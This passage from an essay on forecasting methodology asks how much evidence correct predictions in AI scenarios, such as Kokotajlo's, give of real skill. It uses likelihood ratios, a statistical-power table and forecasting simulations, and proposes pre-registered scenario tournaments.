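In Kokotajlo's case, it is hard to find hits that are both unexpected and independent. His best candidate is the prediction that longer running time would become a main way of improving AI. If informed people in 2021 would have given this a 5% chance, it is strong evidence of skill. But the underlying ideas were already circulating, and if they would have given it 20%, the ratio drops to 2. Nobody recorded the figure at the time, and a grader who estimates it now is prone to hindsight bias.

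The essay also correctly predicted that chatbots would come first, then longer reasoning, then working assistants. Three events can occur in six orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Even a writer who knew the order for certain would be only six times as likely to get it right, so the ratio is at most 6. It must be lower in practice, because working assistants build on chatbots and few people would have put them first.

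The reply therefore justifies a larger update than the hit rate alone does, but a smaller one than the lottery example implies. Detail in a scenario is impressive only where it could easily have been different, and much of the detail in these two scenarios follows from the premise.

### What data would settle the matter

To test for skill, a grader could collect claims where scenarios and a fixed baseline disagree, and see which is right more often. If neither has an advantage, each should be right half the time. The next table gives the number of independent disagreements needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the usual 5% significance level. The last two columns convert this into a number of scenarios, assuming 20 disagreements per scenario.

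| Share of disagreements the scenarios win | Independent claims needed | Scenarios needed if $r$ = 0.05 | Scenarios needed if $r$ = 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 194 | 19 | 47 |
| 70% | 47 | 5 | 12 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 | 5 |

Two scenarios could therefore reveal only a very large advantage, and only if their claims were almost unrelated. The conversion also assumes that the scenarios are independent. Twelve scenarios written in the same year about the same boom would provide much less evidence than twelve independent ones, so the collection would need to cover different periods and subjects and include authors who expect slow progress.

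Probabilities help the grader use each claim fully, but small advantages are still hard to detect. If the real chance of each event is 40%, the author's forecast is also 40% and the baseline is 5%, about 40 independent claims are enough to detect the difference with the logarithmic score. If the real chance and the author's forecast are both 30% and the baseline is 20%, it takes about 600.

Simulations give similar numbers. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with others who make noisy estimates of it. With 100 independent questions, even a fairly large gap in accuracy was statistically significant less than half the time. In a contest of 50 questions, the least accurate forecaster still beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and a forecaster with half as much noise as the least accurate one beat it about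 24% of the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to separate a good forecaster from a great one.

Nobody will extract 1,000 independent claims from AI scenarios soon. A more practical plan would be for a dozen or more authors to register scenarios on the same date, with a probability for each claim. They would also all answer the same list of perhaps 100 questions. An outside group would write the list, set the baselines and publish all the grades, including those of authors who had since been forgotten. Sarma and colleagues recommend something close to this for AI forecasting in general. They want independent groups to compare influential models with outcomes as evidence arrives, and funders to support tournaments on intermediate milestones.

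Pooling scenarios from a dozen authors would show whether scenario writers tend to beat simple rules, but it would show much less about any one author. Showing that a particular author wins 70% of disagreements, at a correlation of 0.2, would require twelve scenarios by that author. At one a year, that would take more than a decade, assuming each year's claims are independent of the last.
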